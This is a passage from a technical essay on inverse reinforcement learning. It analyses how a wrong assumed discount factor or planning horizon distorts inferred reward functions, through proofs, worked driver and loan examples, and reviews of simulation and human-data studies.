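Suppose first that γₑ ≠ γ̂. Building R† with γ₁ = γ̂ gives two reward functions that the assumed model cannot distinguish but that are a distance of 1 apart at γₑ. This violates condition 2 for every ε below 1. The argument does not use the demonstrator's γ, so the model fails even on data from a demonstrator whose discount factor is γ̂. This is the ambiguity from the previous section. It applies to the way Xu and colleagues judge inferred rewards, where γₑ equals γ.

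Condition 2 concerns correctly specified data, but condition 1 also fails when the discount factor is misspecified. If R fits the observed behaviour under γ̂, then so does R + αR† for every number α. The ordering of R + αR† at γₑ is close to that of R† when α is large and positive, and close to that of −R† when α is large and negative. No true reward function can be close to both orderings.

Now suppose that γₑ = γ̂, so that γₑ ≠ γ. This time R† is built with γ₁ = γ. Two demonstrators with the rewards R† and −R† want opposite things but behave identically. By condition 3, there is some reward function R₃ that fits their shared behaviour under the assumed model. By condition 1, R₃ must be within ε of both true rewards. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct path, then gives

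1 = d(R†, −R†) ≤ d(R†, R₃) + d(R₃, −R†) ≤ 2ε

So ε must be at least 0.5. This is the bias from the previous section. The algorithm has to give the same answer for two demonstrators with opposite goals, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

If γₑ differs from both γ̂ and γ, both arguments apply.

The error can exceed 0.5, a figure that comes from the method of proof. Both versions of the three-state example reach a distance of 1, because the inferred and true rewards favour different routes. For the two noisy models, the error can be arbitrarily close to 1 in any non-trivial environment.

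Suppose γₑ = γ̂, and consider the behaviour that the assumed model predicts for −R†. Some reward function R produces exactly this behaviour under the demonstrator's γ, and so does R + αR† for every α. If the demonstrator's true reward is R + αR† with a very large α, its ordering is almost that of R†, but the algorithm infers the ordering of −R†.

### What it means to have no guarantee

Any error in γ̂, however small, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, in the sense that no guarantee covers all demonstrators. The inferred reward may still be accurate for a particular demonstrator. How often large errors arise in practice is a separate question.

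What happens as γ̂ approaches γ depends on whether the problem is bias or ambiguity. With bias alone, the error for any one demonstrator with a non-trivial reward function shrinks to zero, because the bias in the inferred reward is (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)]. But no single margin of error in γ̂ is safe for every demonstrator. In the reversed three-state example, an error of 0.001 is harmless for a demonstrator who has to repay 200, but not for one who has to repay 2,000.

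The longer paper makes it possible to calculate a safe margin for a given demonstrator. Skalse and Abate show that changing a reward function R moves it by a STARC distance of at most ε, for ε below 0.5, if the Euclidean length of the change is no more than

‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε)

For small ε, this is about 2ε times the length of the canonical representative. (The conference paper has ε/2 in place of ε inside the arcsine, which makes the limit half as large as it should be.)

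When applied to the bias, the formula shows that a demonstrator is vulnerable when future values are large and the available policies differ only slightly. This is because the bias grows with the value of the states ahead, while ‖c(R)‖ reflects how much the demonstrator's choices matter. The demonstrator with a large loan is in this position.

The patient driver is less vulnerable, even though an error in γ̂ changes the inferred reward for driving to the shop by four times as much. The canonical representative has a length of about 0.3, so the distance at γₑ = γ̂ is guaranteed to stay below 0.1 if γ̂ is too low by no more than about 0.014. The true margin is much wider, because the inferred reward always favours the detour and the true reward also favours it when the discount factor is above 0.75. The ordering therefore stays right until γ̂ falls below 0.75.

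With ambiguity, the reward functions that fit the behaviour include pairs almost 1 apart as long as γ̂ and γₑ differ at all. Moving γ̂ closer to γₑ changes only how large the misleading rewards have to be. Whether the algorithm makes a mistake depends on which of the fitting reward functions it picks. In the original three-state example, picking X = 0 gives exactly the right answer.

An inferred reward can also be completely wrong at one γₑ and completely right at another. In the anchored driver example, a γ̂ of 0.5 led to an inferred reward of 0.6 for driving to the shop. Going straight home is worth 2 under both the inferred and the true reward. At γₑ = 0.5, the detour is worth 2.6 under the inferred reward but 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards give different best routes and the distance is 1. At γₑ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 under the inferred reward and 2.6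 under the true reward. The inferred value is too high, but the detour is the best route under both rewards, so the distance is 0.

### Why a wrong temperature is harmless

Some parameters can be wrong without causing this problem. One is β, the reliability parameter in Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate call the temperature. An algorithm can assume any positive β and still recover the right policy ordering if the rest of the model is correct.

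This is because β only appears multiplied by Q\*, and multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies Q\* by the same constant. Suppose the driver has β = 1 and stops at the shop on about 65 percent of evenings, but the algorithm assumes β = 5. Since β = 5 implies a reliable driver, the algorithm infers from the frequent trips straight home that the choice hardly matters. The rewards −0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, each a fifth of the true value, fit the behaviour perfectly. They also rank all policies correctly, so the STARC distance is 0. The weight α in the maximum causal entropy model works the same way.

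The rewards are still the wrong size, which would matter to someone weighing this driver's preferences against another person's, but they rank the driver's own options correctly.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for both noisy models, a wrong temperature is the only kind of misspecification that always preserves the policy ordering. The temperature can even vary with the demonstrator's reward function. If only the optimal policies need to be right, Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more. The demonstrator's mistakes can then follow any pattern, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions remain the most likely. Even then, the model cannot be wrong about γ. The optimality model has no such tolerance for any kind of misspecification.

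A theorem by Skalse and Abate explains the contrast between β and γ. When distances are measured at γ̂, a noisy model f is ε-robust to a different model g exactly when g is equivalent to changing the reward function by a distance of at most ε and then applying f. A wrong β is equivalent to multiplying all rewards by a constant, which is a distance of 0, whereas a wrong γ is equivalent to adding (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)] to the reward for each action. This added term depends on what the demonstrator expects to happen next, and for some demonstrators it outweighs the rest of the reward function.

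## Is the worst case a fair guide to ordinary cases?

One bad pair of reward functions is enough for a behavioural model to fail the test in Theorem 4. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model could fail it and still work well for most demonstrators. The bad pairs look contrived. In the three-state example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor did harm only when rewards of more than 100 almost cancelled each other out.

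How often ambiguity does harm depends on how algorithms choose between reward functions, because the algorithm adds these large rewards to the reward function it infers. The harm from bias depends on what people want, because there the large rewards are part of the demonstrator's own reward function.

### Do plausible assumptions remove the problem?

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate argue that for every true reward function, there are others that fit the same behaviour but rank policies very differently, so it hardly matters whether demonstrators with strange reward functions are rare.

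When γ̂ and γₑ differ, some rival reward functions have almost the same policy ordering as R†, and others have almost the same ordering as −R†. Any non-trivial true reward function is at least 90 degrees from either R† or −R†. So even when the true reward function is ordinary, a reward function that fits perfectly can be at a STARC distance of about 0.71 or more from it.

Skalse and Abate apply this reply to every case of a wrong γ̂, but it doesn't work for bias alone. Bias does serious harm only when the demonstrator has large future values and small stakes, and an assumption about the demonstrator can rule out such cases. An observer who knew that all drivers resembled the patient driver could ignore an error of 0.01.

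Assumptions about the algorithm alone don't rule out large errors. Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward functions that fit some behaviour are up to δ apart, any fixed rule for choosing among them, such as picking the smallest, errs by at least δ/2 for some demonstrator.

A joint assumption is more promising. The true reward function belongs to some limited class, and the algorithm considers only that class.

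### Limiting the potential

Suppose two reward functions differ by shaping with γ̂, and the potential Φ always lies between −B and B. The leftover reward for arriving in a state is (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′), which is at most |γ̂ − γ|B in size. The discounted number of arrivals is 1/(1−γ). Apart from the term −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all policies, the shaping therefore changes a policy's value under γ by at most

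|γ̂ − γ| · B / (1 − γ)

One policy's value may rise by as much as the bound while another's falls by as much, so the ranking of two policies cannot change if their values differ by more than twice the bound.

| Demonstrator's γ | Bound if γ̂ is off by 0.01 | Bound if γ̂ is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1B | 0.01B |
| 0.99 | B | 0.1B |
| 0.999 | 10B | B |

The error now shrinks in proportion to the misspecification, but a long horizon magnifies it. The bound is B times the relative error in the horizon, measured against the assumed horizon. If the demonstrator looks 100 steps ahead and the assumed horizon is 50 steps, the relative error is 100 percent and the bound is B.

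No smaller bound would work in general. In the three-state example where the agent can stay in s₁, a potential of −X made staying there forever worth 0.2X, exactly what the formula gives for γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.01. An agent that only passed through s₁ gained 0.01X, so the bound is pessimistic for agents that don't stay long in states with extreme potentials.

A particular B is hard to justify because nobody observes the potential. A limit on the rewards themselves is easier to defend, but it constrains the potential only loosely. If no reward is larger than r in size, two reward functions differ by at most 2r on any transition, and these differences can add up over the assumed horizon to a potential of 2r/(1−γ̂). With γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.98, the resulting bound is 100r, which is also the largest return any policy could earn, so the guarantee is uninformative. With γ̂ = 0.989, the bound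 falls to about 18r, which is at least informative.

### Limiting the form of the reward function

Other restrictions remove the ambiguity by making shaping impossible. Skalse and Abate give the example of the class of reward functions that reward only a single transition. Shaping spreads reward over several transitions, so no two members of this class differ by shaping. Letting the reward depend only on the state and action helps much less. It eliminates S′-redistribution, but an algorithm can still add γ̂E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each action, for any potential Φ.

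Many algorithms restrict the reward further, letting it depend only on the current state. Two such reward functions can fit the same behaviour only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every available action, since otherwise the shaping would depend on the action. In the three-state example, s₁ and s₂ must therefore have equal potentials, which rules out the misleading rewards.

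Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often an environment allows state-only rewards to be identified. They treat the unknown transition probabilities as random. Their condition for identifiability is that P − I has a rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and I is the identity matrix. They prove that this condition holds with high probability as the number of states grows, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result. They conclude from it that the behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

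The condition is too weak for that conclusion. It concerns average movements under one policy, whereas the evidence about rewards comes from differences between actions. If the demonstrator had a real choice in only one of 900 states, the condition could still hold, but the behaviour would put just one constraint on 900 potentials. A sufficient condition is that only a constant potential has the same expected next value for every action in every state. Random transition probabilities almost always meet this condition too, provided each state offers at least two actions. The optimistic conclusion therefore still holds for the environments Zhang and colleagues have in mind, but these are unusual because almost any state can lead directly to almost any other. Zhang and colleagues also let γ approach 1 and don't consider a wrong value of γ.

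A reward function built from a few features, such as distance and traffic, leaves the algorithm fewer numbers to adjust. Ambiguity remains only if some combination of the features amounts to shaping. Suppose one feature counts drives to the shop and another counts dinners brought home. With γ̂ = 0.9, raising the first weight by 0.9 and lowering the second by 1 is the same as giving the shop a potential of 1, so the weights are ambiguous. If the observer knows the reward for driving to the shop, the behaviour determines the weight on dinner.

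Choosing the smallest reward function that fits also gives a unique answer, but it may be wrong. For the patient driver, that answer is the canonical representative at a discount factor of 0.9. For the hurried driver, with a discount factor of 0.5, it assigns about 0.17 to the detour and about −0.32 to going straight home, reversing their true order.

### When the truth lies outside the class

All these restrictions assume that the true reward function belongs to the restricted class. The driver's reward function isn't state-only, because arriving home is worth 4 with dinner and 2 without it, although the state is the same.

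A state-only reward function can still fit the driver's behaviour perfectly. The detour is worth 0.6 more than going straight home, and with γ̂ = 0.9 the algorithm reproduces this by making a step at the shop worth 0.67 more than a step at home. If the driver could linger at the shop, staying there forever would earn more under this reward function than going home, although the real driver wants to go home and eat. This error occurs even though the discount factor is correct, and the perfect fit does not reveal it.

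Skalse and Abate also caution that a model with the wrong parameter may not be robust, even within a class that excludes shaping. A Boltzmann-rational model can recover the right ordering only if the wrong parameter has the same effect on behaviour as a change in β. They make this point about wrong transition probabilities, but it also applies to γ. A reward r that is n steps away is worth γⁿr, so changing γ alters distant values by a larger proportion than near ones, an effect that no single β can reproduce.

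### Bias in a single number

Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of r after 100 steps. The observer knows the value of the immediate reward, which leaves r as the only unknown and rules out shaping. Indifference means γ¹⁰⁰r = 1. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, r is about 2.7, but an observer who assumes 0.98 infers about 7.5.

In general, for a delay of n steps, the inferred reward is (γ/γ̂)ⁿ times the true one.

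| Delay in steps | True r (γ = 0.99) | Inferred r (γ̂ = 0.98) | Inferred ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 7.54 | 2.76 |
| 300 | 20.4 | 429 | 21 |

The example uses ordinary rewards, and nothing in it is designed to cancel. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor, instead of 0.01, would inflate the 100-step reward by only 11 percent. The inflation therefore shrinks with the error, but it grows exponentially with the delay.

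The inflated reward reproduces the choice the observer saw, but gives the wrong prediction when the delay changes. Suppose the person can now have the same later reward after 50 steps, or a reward of 2 immediately. To the person, the later reward is worth 2.73 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.65, so they take the 2. In the observer's model, it is worth 7.54 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 2.75, so the model predicts that they will wait.

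A limit on the potential doesn't prevent this kind of error. For the two noisy models, the inferred reward equals the true reward, plus shaping with γ, plus a leftover of

(γ̂ − γ) · E[Φ(s′) − V(s′)]

where V is the demonstrator's own value function. Even if the algorithm adds no potential of its own, the term containing V remains. The earlier bound then applies with the largest value of V in place of B, and V can be large whenever people care about distant things.

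*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reaches a related result for several experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, the set of reward functions that reproduce the experts' optimal policies may not contain the true one, and may even be empty.

### Tiny changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove another negative result in Theorem 3 of their conference paper. It concerns any small difference between the behaviour the model predicts and the behaviour the algorithm receives, and is not specific to discounting. Such differences are unavoidable, if only because observers estimate a policy from a limited number of choices.

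A model is robust to small differences if reward functions that are far apart always produce noticeably different policies. Theorem 3 shows that no continuous behavioural model has this property. A model is continuous if a slight change in the rewards changes the policy only slightly, as in both noisy models. For any distance between policies, however small, some pair of reward functions with exactly opposite orderings produces policies within that distance of each other.

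Two rewards can be at the maximum STARC distance and still produce almost the same behavior. Suppose going straight home is worth 2 to a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1. The driver stops at the shop on 50.025 percent of evenings if the detour is worth 2.001, and on 49.975 percent if it is worth 1.999. The STARC distance is 1 because the two rewards rank the options in opposite order, but it would take about four million evenings for the standard error of the estimated stopping rate to fall to 0.025 percentage points, the difference between each rate and 50 percent.

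Skalse and Abate show that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size, or even a fixed size, doesn't exclude those whose owners hardly care what happens. If we add the same large shaping term to two tiny reward functions with opposite orderings, both become as big as required, but the choices still hardly matter. The nearly indifferent driver, for example, already has sizeable rewards for each trip.

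A limit does work if it applies to the canonical representative c(R), which has shaping removed. For either noisy model, suppose the length of c(R) lies between two fixed positive numbers. Then reward functions at least ε apart produce policies that differ by at least some fixed amount, so a sufficiently accurate estimate of the policy guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. In practice, this assumes that the demonstrator cares about their choices, but not so much that they never make a visible mistake.

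Theorem 3 is also less alarming than it sounds, because mistaking one nearly indifferent driver for the other loses only 0.001 per evening. The STARC distance is large only because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is just as small. The loss from a wrong discount factor isn't always this small. In the reversed three-state example, a demonstrator who borrows 19,000 on entering s₁ and repays 20,000 on leaving it behaves just like one with no loan. At γₑ = 0.94, the detour is worth 200 to this demonstrator and the direct route is worth 1, so they lose 199 if they follow an algorithm that recommends the direct route.

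### What a typical-case theorem would need

Skalse and Abate sketch a probabilistic version of their test. It uses a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and assumes that the algorithm returns a member of this set whenever one fits the data. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They suggest sets of simple or sparse reward functions, and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

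Simplicity and sparsity protect less against the worst case than they seem to. R† is both simple and sparse, since it involves only arrivals in one state and departures from it. A reward like this is also plausible, because loans, tuition fees and pension contributions all involve large sums at different times that may nearly cancel after discounting.

A typical-case theorem would need a probability distribution over demonstrators, a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, and a stated γₑ. For bias alone, with a noisy model, such a theorem follows almost immediately. Each demonstrator's error shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ, so for any fixed distribution over non-trivial reward functions, the probability of an error larger than ε also shrinks to zero. How fast this probability shrinks depends on how often the distribution produces demonstrators with large future values and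 small stakes.

In the three-state example, let γ = 0.95, and suppose first that the rewards for the direct route, for entering s₁ and for leaving s₁ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a second case, everyone who enters s₁ takes a loan on terms that are fair at γ = 0.95. The repayment has a standard deviation of 100, and the other influences on the choice are as small as in the first case.

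| Demonstrators | Wrong ranking if γ̂ = 0.94 | Wrong ranking if γ̂ = 0.949 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rewards | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| Loans on fair terms | 20% | 2.2% |

The difference depends on the demonstrator's rewards canceling, not just on their size. If the rewards for entering and leaving were both typically 100 but unrelated, the error rate at γ̂ = 0.94 would be only about 0.17 percent. A researcher therefore needs to know whether people in a given setting face trade-offs between now and later that leave them nearly indifferent.

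### Learning from more than one environment

Recent work on transferable rewards addresses the ambiguity by using additional environments instead of assumptions about the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a learned reward still leads to good behaviour when the transition probabilities change. Observing at least two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different transition probabilities is enough for the learned reward to transfer to any new transition probabilities. One expert is enough if the change is small and a further condition holds. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the algorithm choose the environments in which to observe the expert, and gives guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs.

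These results are about differences in transition probabilities. A wrong γ̂ can still make the inferred rewards wrong after the ambiguity has gone. Suppose the observer knows that going straight home is worth 2 to the patient driver, but doesn't know the rewards for driving to the shop and for bringing dinner home. The observer learns from the driver's behaviour that the detour is worth 2.6 on ordinary evenings. On other evenings, roadworks add a step with no reward before the driver gets home with dinner, and the observer learns that the detour is worth −1 + 0.81 × 4 = 2.24.

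With γ̂ = 0.9, these two observations give the true rewards, −1 for driving to the shop and 4 for dinner. With γ̂ = 0.5, they give 1.88 and 1.44, so the driver appears to enjoy the trip more than the meal. Each solution is unique and fits the observations perfectly. A third kind of evening, with two extra steps, would reveal the mistake, because the detour would be worth about 1.92 to the driver, while the rewards inferred with γ̂ = 0.5 imply 2.06.

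## What happens in experiments when the assumed horizon is wrong?

The theorems concern the worst possible demonstrator. To measure how much a wrong horizon distorts the rewards inferred from more ordinary demonstrators, researchers have mostly used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it.

### Treating short-sighted people as patient

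Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report an early and broad set of such simulations in *Human irrationality*, first circulated in 2019 as *Irrationality can help reward inference*. They gave simulated people one of eight biases by altering the equation that an optimal planner solves. Three biases concern time. One lowers γ. Another sets a hard planning limit, so the person counts all rewards in the next h steps equally and ignores everything later. The third is hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount factor varies from step to step. The other five include random mistakes and optimism about chance events.

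The first environments were 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.99. Only three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each reward function. A second environment was a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two prizes.

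Chan and colleagues measured reward error by log loss, the negative log of the probability the observer ends up assigning to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who has seen nothing and treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely has a log loss of log 64, about 4.2.

When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In the grid, this happened because a person who plans no more than four steps ahead considers only the nearer, smaller prize and heads for it. The Boltzmann observer assumes that this person has also considered the larger prize, and concludes that the two are worth nearly the same.

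Inference with the wrong discount factor can be worse than no inference. In the driver example from the earlier sections, suppose the observer knows every reward except the one for coming home with dinner, which is equally likely to be 1 or 4. A driver with γ = 0.5 goes straight home in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from the behaviour. An observer who knows that γ = 0.5 stays at 50 percent, with a log loss of 0.69. An observer who assumes γ̂ = 0.9 and β = 10 thinks that a driver who valued dinner at 4 would almost certainly have stopped at the shop. After one evening, this observer gives that value a probability of only 0.25 percent, so the log loss is 6.0 if it is the true value. Averaged over the two possible drivers, the log loss is 3.0 after one evening and 6.0 after two, so more data makes the inference worse.

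Log loss is very high when the observer is confident and wrong, and confusing two reward functions with the same optimal actions raises it as much as confusing two with opposite optimal actions. "Worse than no inference" therefore describes the accuracy of the observer's beliefs, not how much a planner would lose by acting on them. The comparison also changes more than the horizon, since the short-sighted people in these simulations reliably choose what looks best to them, while the Boltzmann model assumes people make mistakes.

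In another experiment, which comes closer to the case of a wrong γ̂, the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and in many cases still did much better than with the Boltzmann model. Observers who assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness, either a low γ when the person had a hard planning limit or the reverse, also beat the Boltzmann model. Skalse and Abate cite these simulations as evidence that the error in the inferred reward can fall as the misspecification falls.

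That doesn't contradict their theorem, because the observer chose from a short list of modest rewards attached to a few states. The list excluded the huge, nearly cancelling rewards that cause trouble in the three-state example. The simulations therefore test bias for fairly ordinary demonstrators and mostly leave out ambiguity.

### How short-sightedness can help

For seven of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues studied, some strength of the bias led to better inference than optimal behaviour did, provided the observer knew the bias exactly and saw enough data. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. The researchers had expected optimal behaviour to be the most informative.

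This happens because an optimal planner may do the same thing under many different reward functions. Suppose dinner is worth either 4 or 8 to the driver. A patient driver with γ = 0.9 stops at the shop in both cases, because the detour is worth 2.6 or 6.2 and going straight home is worth 2. For a hurried driver with γ = 0.5, the detour is worth 1 or 3, so this driver stops only if dinner is worth 8. An observer who knows the hurried driver's discount factor can therefore tell from a single evening how much dinner is worth.

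The ice environment gave the same result. In one comparison, the larger prize was worth 4 and the smaller prize was worth either 1 or nothing. The optimal planner took the long way round a hole to the larger prize in both cases. A person with a five-step limit went for the smaller prize only when it was worth 1, so their choice revealed its value.

Chan and colleagues then used a driving simulator in which a car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, each lasting a tenth of a second, then carried out the first step and planned again. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. A separate algorithm estimated all the reward weights at once.

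| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated weights to true ones | Return from using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a seven-step horizon, the driver merged the same way regardless of the weight on speed, and the log loss was almost exactly 1.386, the value for guessing uniformly among four options. With a horizon of three or five steps, drivers who put a high weight on speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

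The last two columns measure different things. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, with 1 for a perfect match. The return is scaled so that the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. With seven steps the weights were far off, but a planner who used them still lost only about 14 percent. The best weights came from the three-step driver and the best return from the five-step driver, so reward error and regret ranked the conditions differently. (All the estimates are somewhat flattering, because the algorithm began its search at the true weights.)

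### Errors that shrink with the mismatch

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked whether a more accurate model of a person always leads to a more accurate estimate of the reward. They measured reward error as the squared distance between the inferred reward parameter θ and the true one. They measured model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-probability lost per choice by predicting with the assumed policy instead of the real one.

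Hong and colleagues' first result is pessimistic. They prove that, whenever actions are continuous, any set of observations could come from a person whose policy hardly differs from the observer's model but whose preferences are far from what the observer infers. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means a stronger preference for numbers near 1. An observer who sees the person pick 1 infers that θ is close to 1. But θ may be close to 0 if the person wildly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that overrating it barely changes the person's policy as a whole.

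They are right that this person is unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed actions and appear for only one value of θ. By contrast, a wrong discount factor shifts the values of many actions smoothly and in a predictable direction.

Their second answer is a bound. It requires the policies to be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. If D is the divergence between the two policies at the true θ, then on average

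(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ 2D/c

With unlimited data, the inferred θ is the one at which the assumed model fits best. At the true θ, the assumed model fits the data worse than the person's actual policy by exactly D. No θ can make it fit better than the actual policy, so the inferred θ improves on the true one by at most D. Moving away from the inferred θ lowers the fit by at least c/2 times the squared distance, so the true θ is at most √(2D/c) from the inferred one.

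Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. The argument above clarifies its role, since c measures how precisely behaviour identifies the reward. If two values of θ fit equally well, the fit can't curve downwards between them, so the condition excludes ambiguity from potential shaping by assumption. The condition is also harder to meet when demonstrators are reliable. In a Boltzmann choice between two options, the curvature is about 25 times smaller when the person picks one option 99 percent of the time than when they pick each half the time. Hong and colleagues give an example that breaks the condition, a small grid in which moving up is the best action for low and high values of θ but not for those in between.

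For a wrong discount factor, they also bound D. Their formula looks complicated, but it amounts to

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |1/(1−γ̂) − 1/(1−γ)|

The last factor is the error in the horizon, counted in steps. The bound shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ, but it can be very loose. For example, discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 give horizons of 50 and 33 steps. With five actions and rewards of up to 4, D can then be as large as 667. If θ must lie between 1 and 4, the squared error is at most 9, so the bound is informative only if c exceeds about 148.

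The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Simulated people crossed an eight-by-four grid containing lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a distant goal worth θ = 3. Their moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The observer assumed they were noisy but far-sighted planners, but they had lower discount factors, which made them more inclined to settle for the waypoint. In all three versions of the grid, small mismatches caused small errors in θ, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

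The analysis of bias predicts this result when only one number is unknown and the trade-off is ordinary. The objection to Euclidean distance has little force here because the waypoint's fixed reward sets the scale, so a higher θ always means a stronger preference for the goal. But an error in θ is still not the same as regret, since inferring 2 instead of 3 causes regret only if it changes the best route.

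Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ was the position of the pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who expected near-perfect play would infer the wrong position. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the observer a model that mixed near-perfect play with this imitation. The error in θ shrank as the imitation was given more weight.

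This experiment involves real human mistakes, but it didn't vary γ or a planning limit. It also improved the observer's model by blending in the right answer, whereas a researcher who makes a model of human patience slightly more realistic has no guarantee of moving straight towards the truth.

### Agents whose planning depth is unknown

Other work does not assume that the observer knows how far ahead people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explored whether an algorithm could learn biases such as short-sightedness from data, and found this difficult without prior knowledge. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) modelled people as planners who search a limited distance ahead, act, and then search again. An observer using this model can attribute a failed plan to limited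 search, whereas an observer who assumes optimal behaviour would have to infer a different goal.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred each agent's goal together with a computation budget, which determines how long a planning algorithm runs before the agent acts. They tested the method on routes, human utterances and chess games. It matched or beat Boltzmann models, and stronger chess players tended to have larger inferred budgets. The tests measured how well the model recovered goals or predicted moves, but didn't compare a full inferred reward function with the true one.

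Letting the discount factor vary can't compensate for every other mistake in the model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who paid too little attention to some hazards and too much to others, then fitted an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model to 100 of the driver's trajectories. Even with adjustable rewards, noise and discount factor, the model couldn't capture the behaviour in the chosen scenario. The experiment measured fit to behaviour and the bias was in attention, so the result doesn't show what a wrong γ̂ would do.

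How much behaviour reveals about the horizon also depends on the environment. Suppose the driver adds up undiscounted rewards within a hard limit. The driver goes straight home with a limit of one step and to the shop with a limit of two or three, so observing more ordinary evenings can't distinguish two from three. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence on the environment to choose experiments. Its simulated agents planned one, two or three steps ahead in a game where players pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree. How much their behaviour revealed about the planning limit depended on the tree, and no single tree was best for every purpose. The rewards in these simulations followed a known distribution, so the errors concern the horizon, not the reward.

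### Real people on simulated roads

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues used data from real people who don't plan to a fixed depth. They cite earlier findings that time pressure makes planning shallower and that the prospect of a large loss can cut it short. If so, no single horizon is right even for one person.

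In the study, 52 people crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtook on a simulated highway. The baseline, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, has no planning limit. It trains a reward function and a policy together until a classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the person's. The new method trains several policies with different planning depths on one shared reward, then learns which depths best match the person in each situation. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes not used for training.

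| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| No planning limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited and changing foresight clearly improved the predictions, although direct imitation did better still. The inferred rewards changed much less, only a little more than they did when the same method was trained twice. The new method's rewards had an average correlation with the baseline's of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Two training runs of the same method gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking.

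The experiment provides only weak evidence that the horizon hardly matters for the inferred reward. Each policy counts rewards up to its own depth, then adds a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond, with γ = 0.99 throughout, so even the shallowest policy is not truly short-sighted. If those estimates were perfect, all depths would lead to the same behaviour, so the policies differ only because of errors in the estimates. A correlation between two sets of rewards also doesn't show whether they rank policies alike, or whether either is close to what the participants wanted.

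Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the problem of a missing true reward by training a network on behaviour for which the reward is already known. The network maps behaviour directly to reward, without a model of how people plan. It came close to the best possible score on a benchmark from Shah and colleagues with suboptimal demonstrators, and its performance on robot tasks also held up when the demonstrations were poor. The researchers judged success mainly by how well a policy trained on the inferred reward performed under the true reward, which is a measure of regret.

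The method doesn't require γ̂, but the people it is used on must behave like the people in the training data. A network trained only on patient drivers would learn that a driver who goes straight home places little value on dinner, so it would misinterpret a hurried driver just as an observer with γ̂ = 0.9 does.

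## Can a horizon shorter than the true one give better results?

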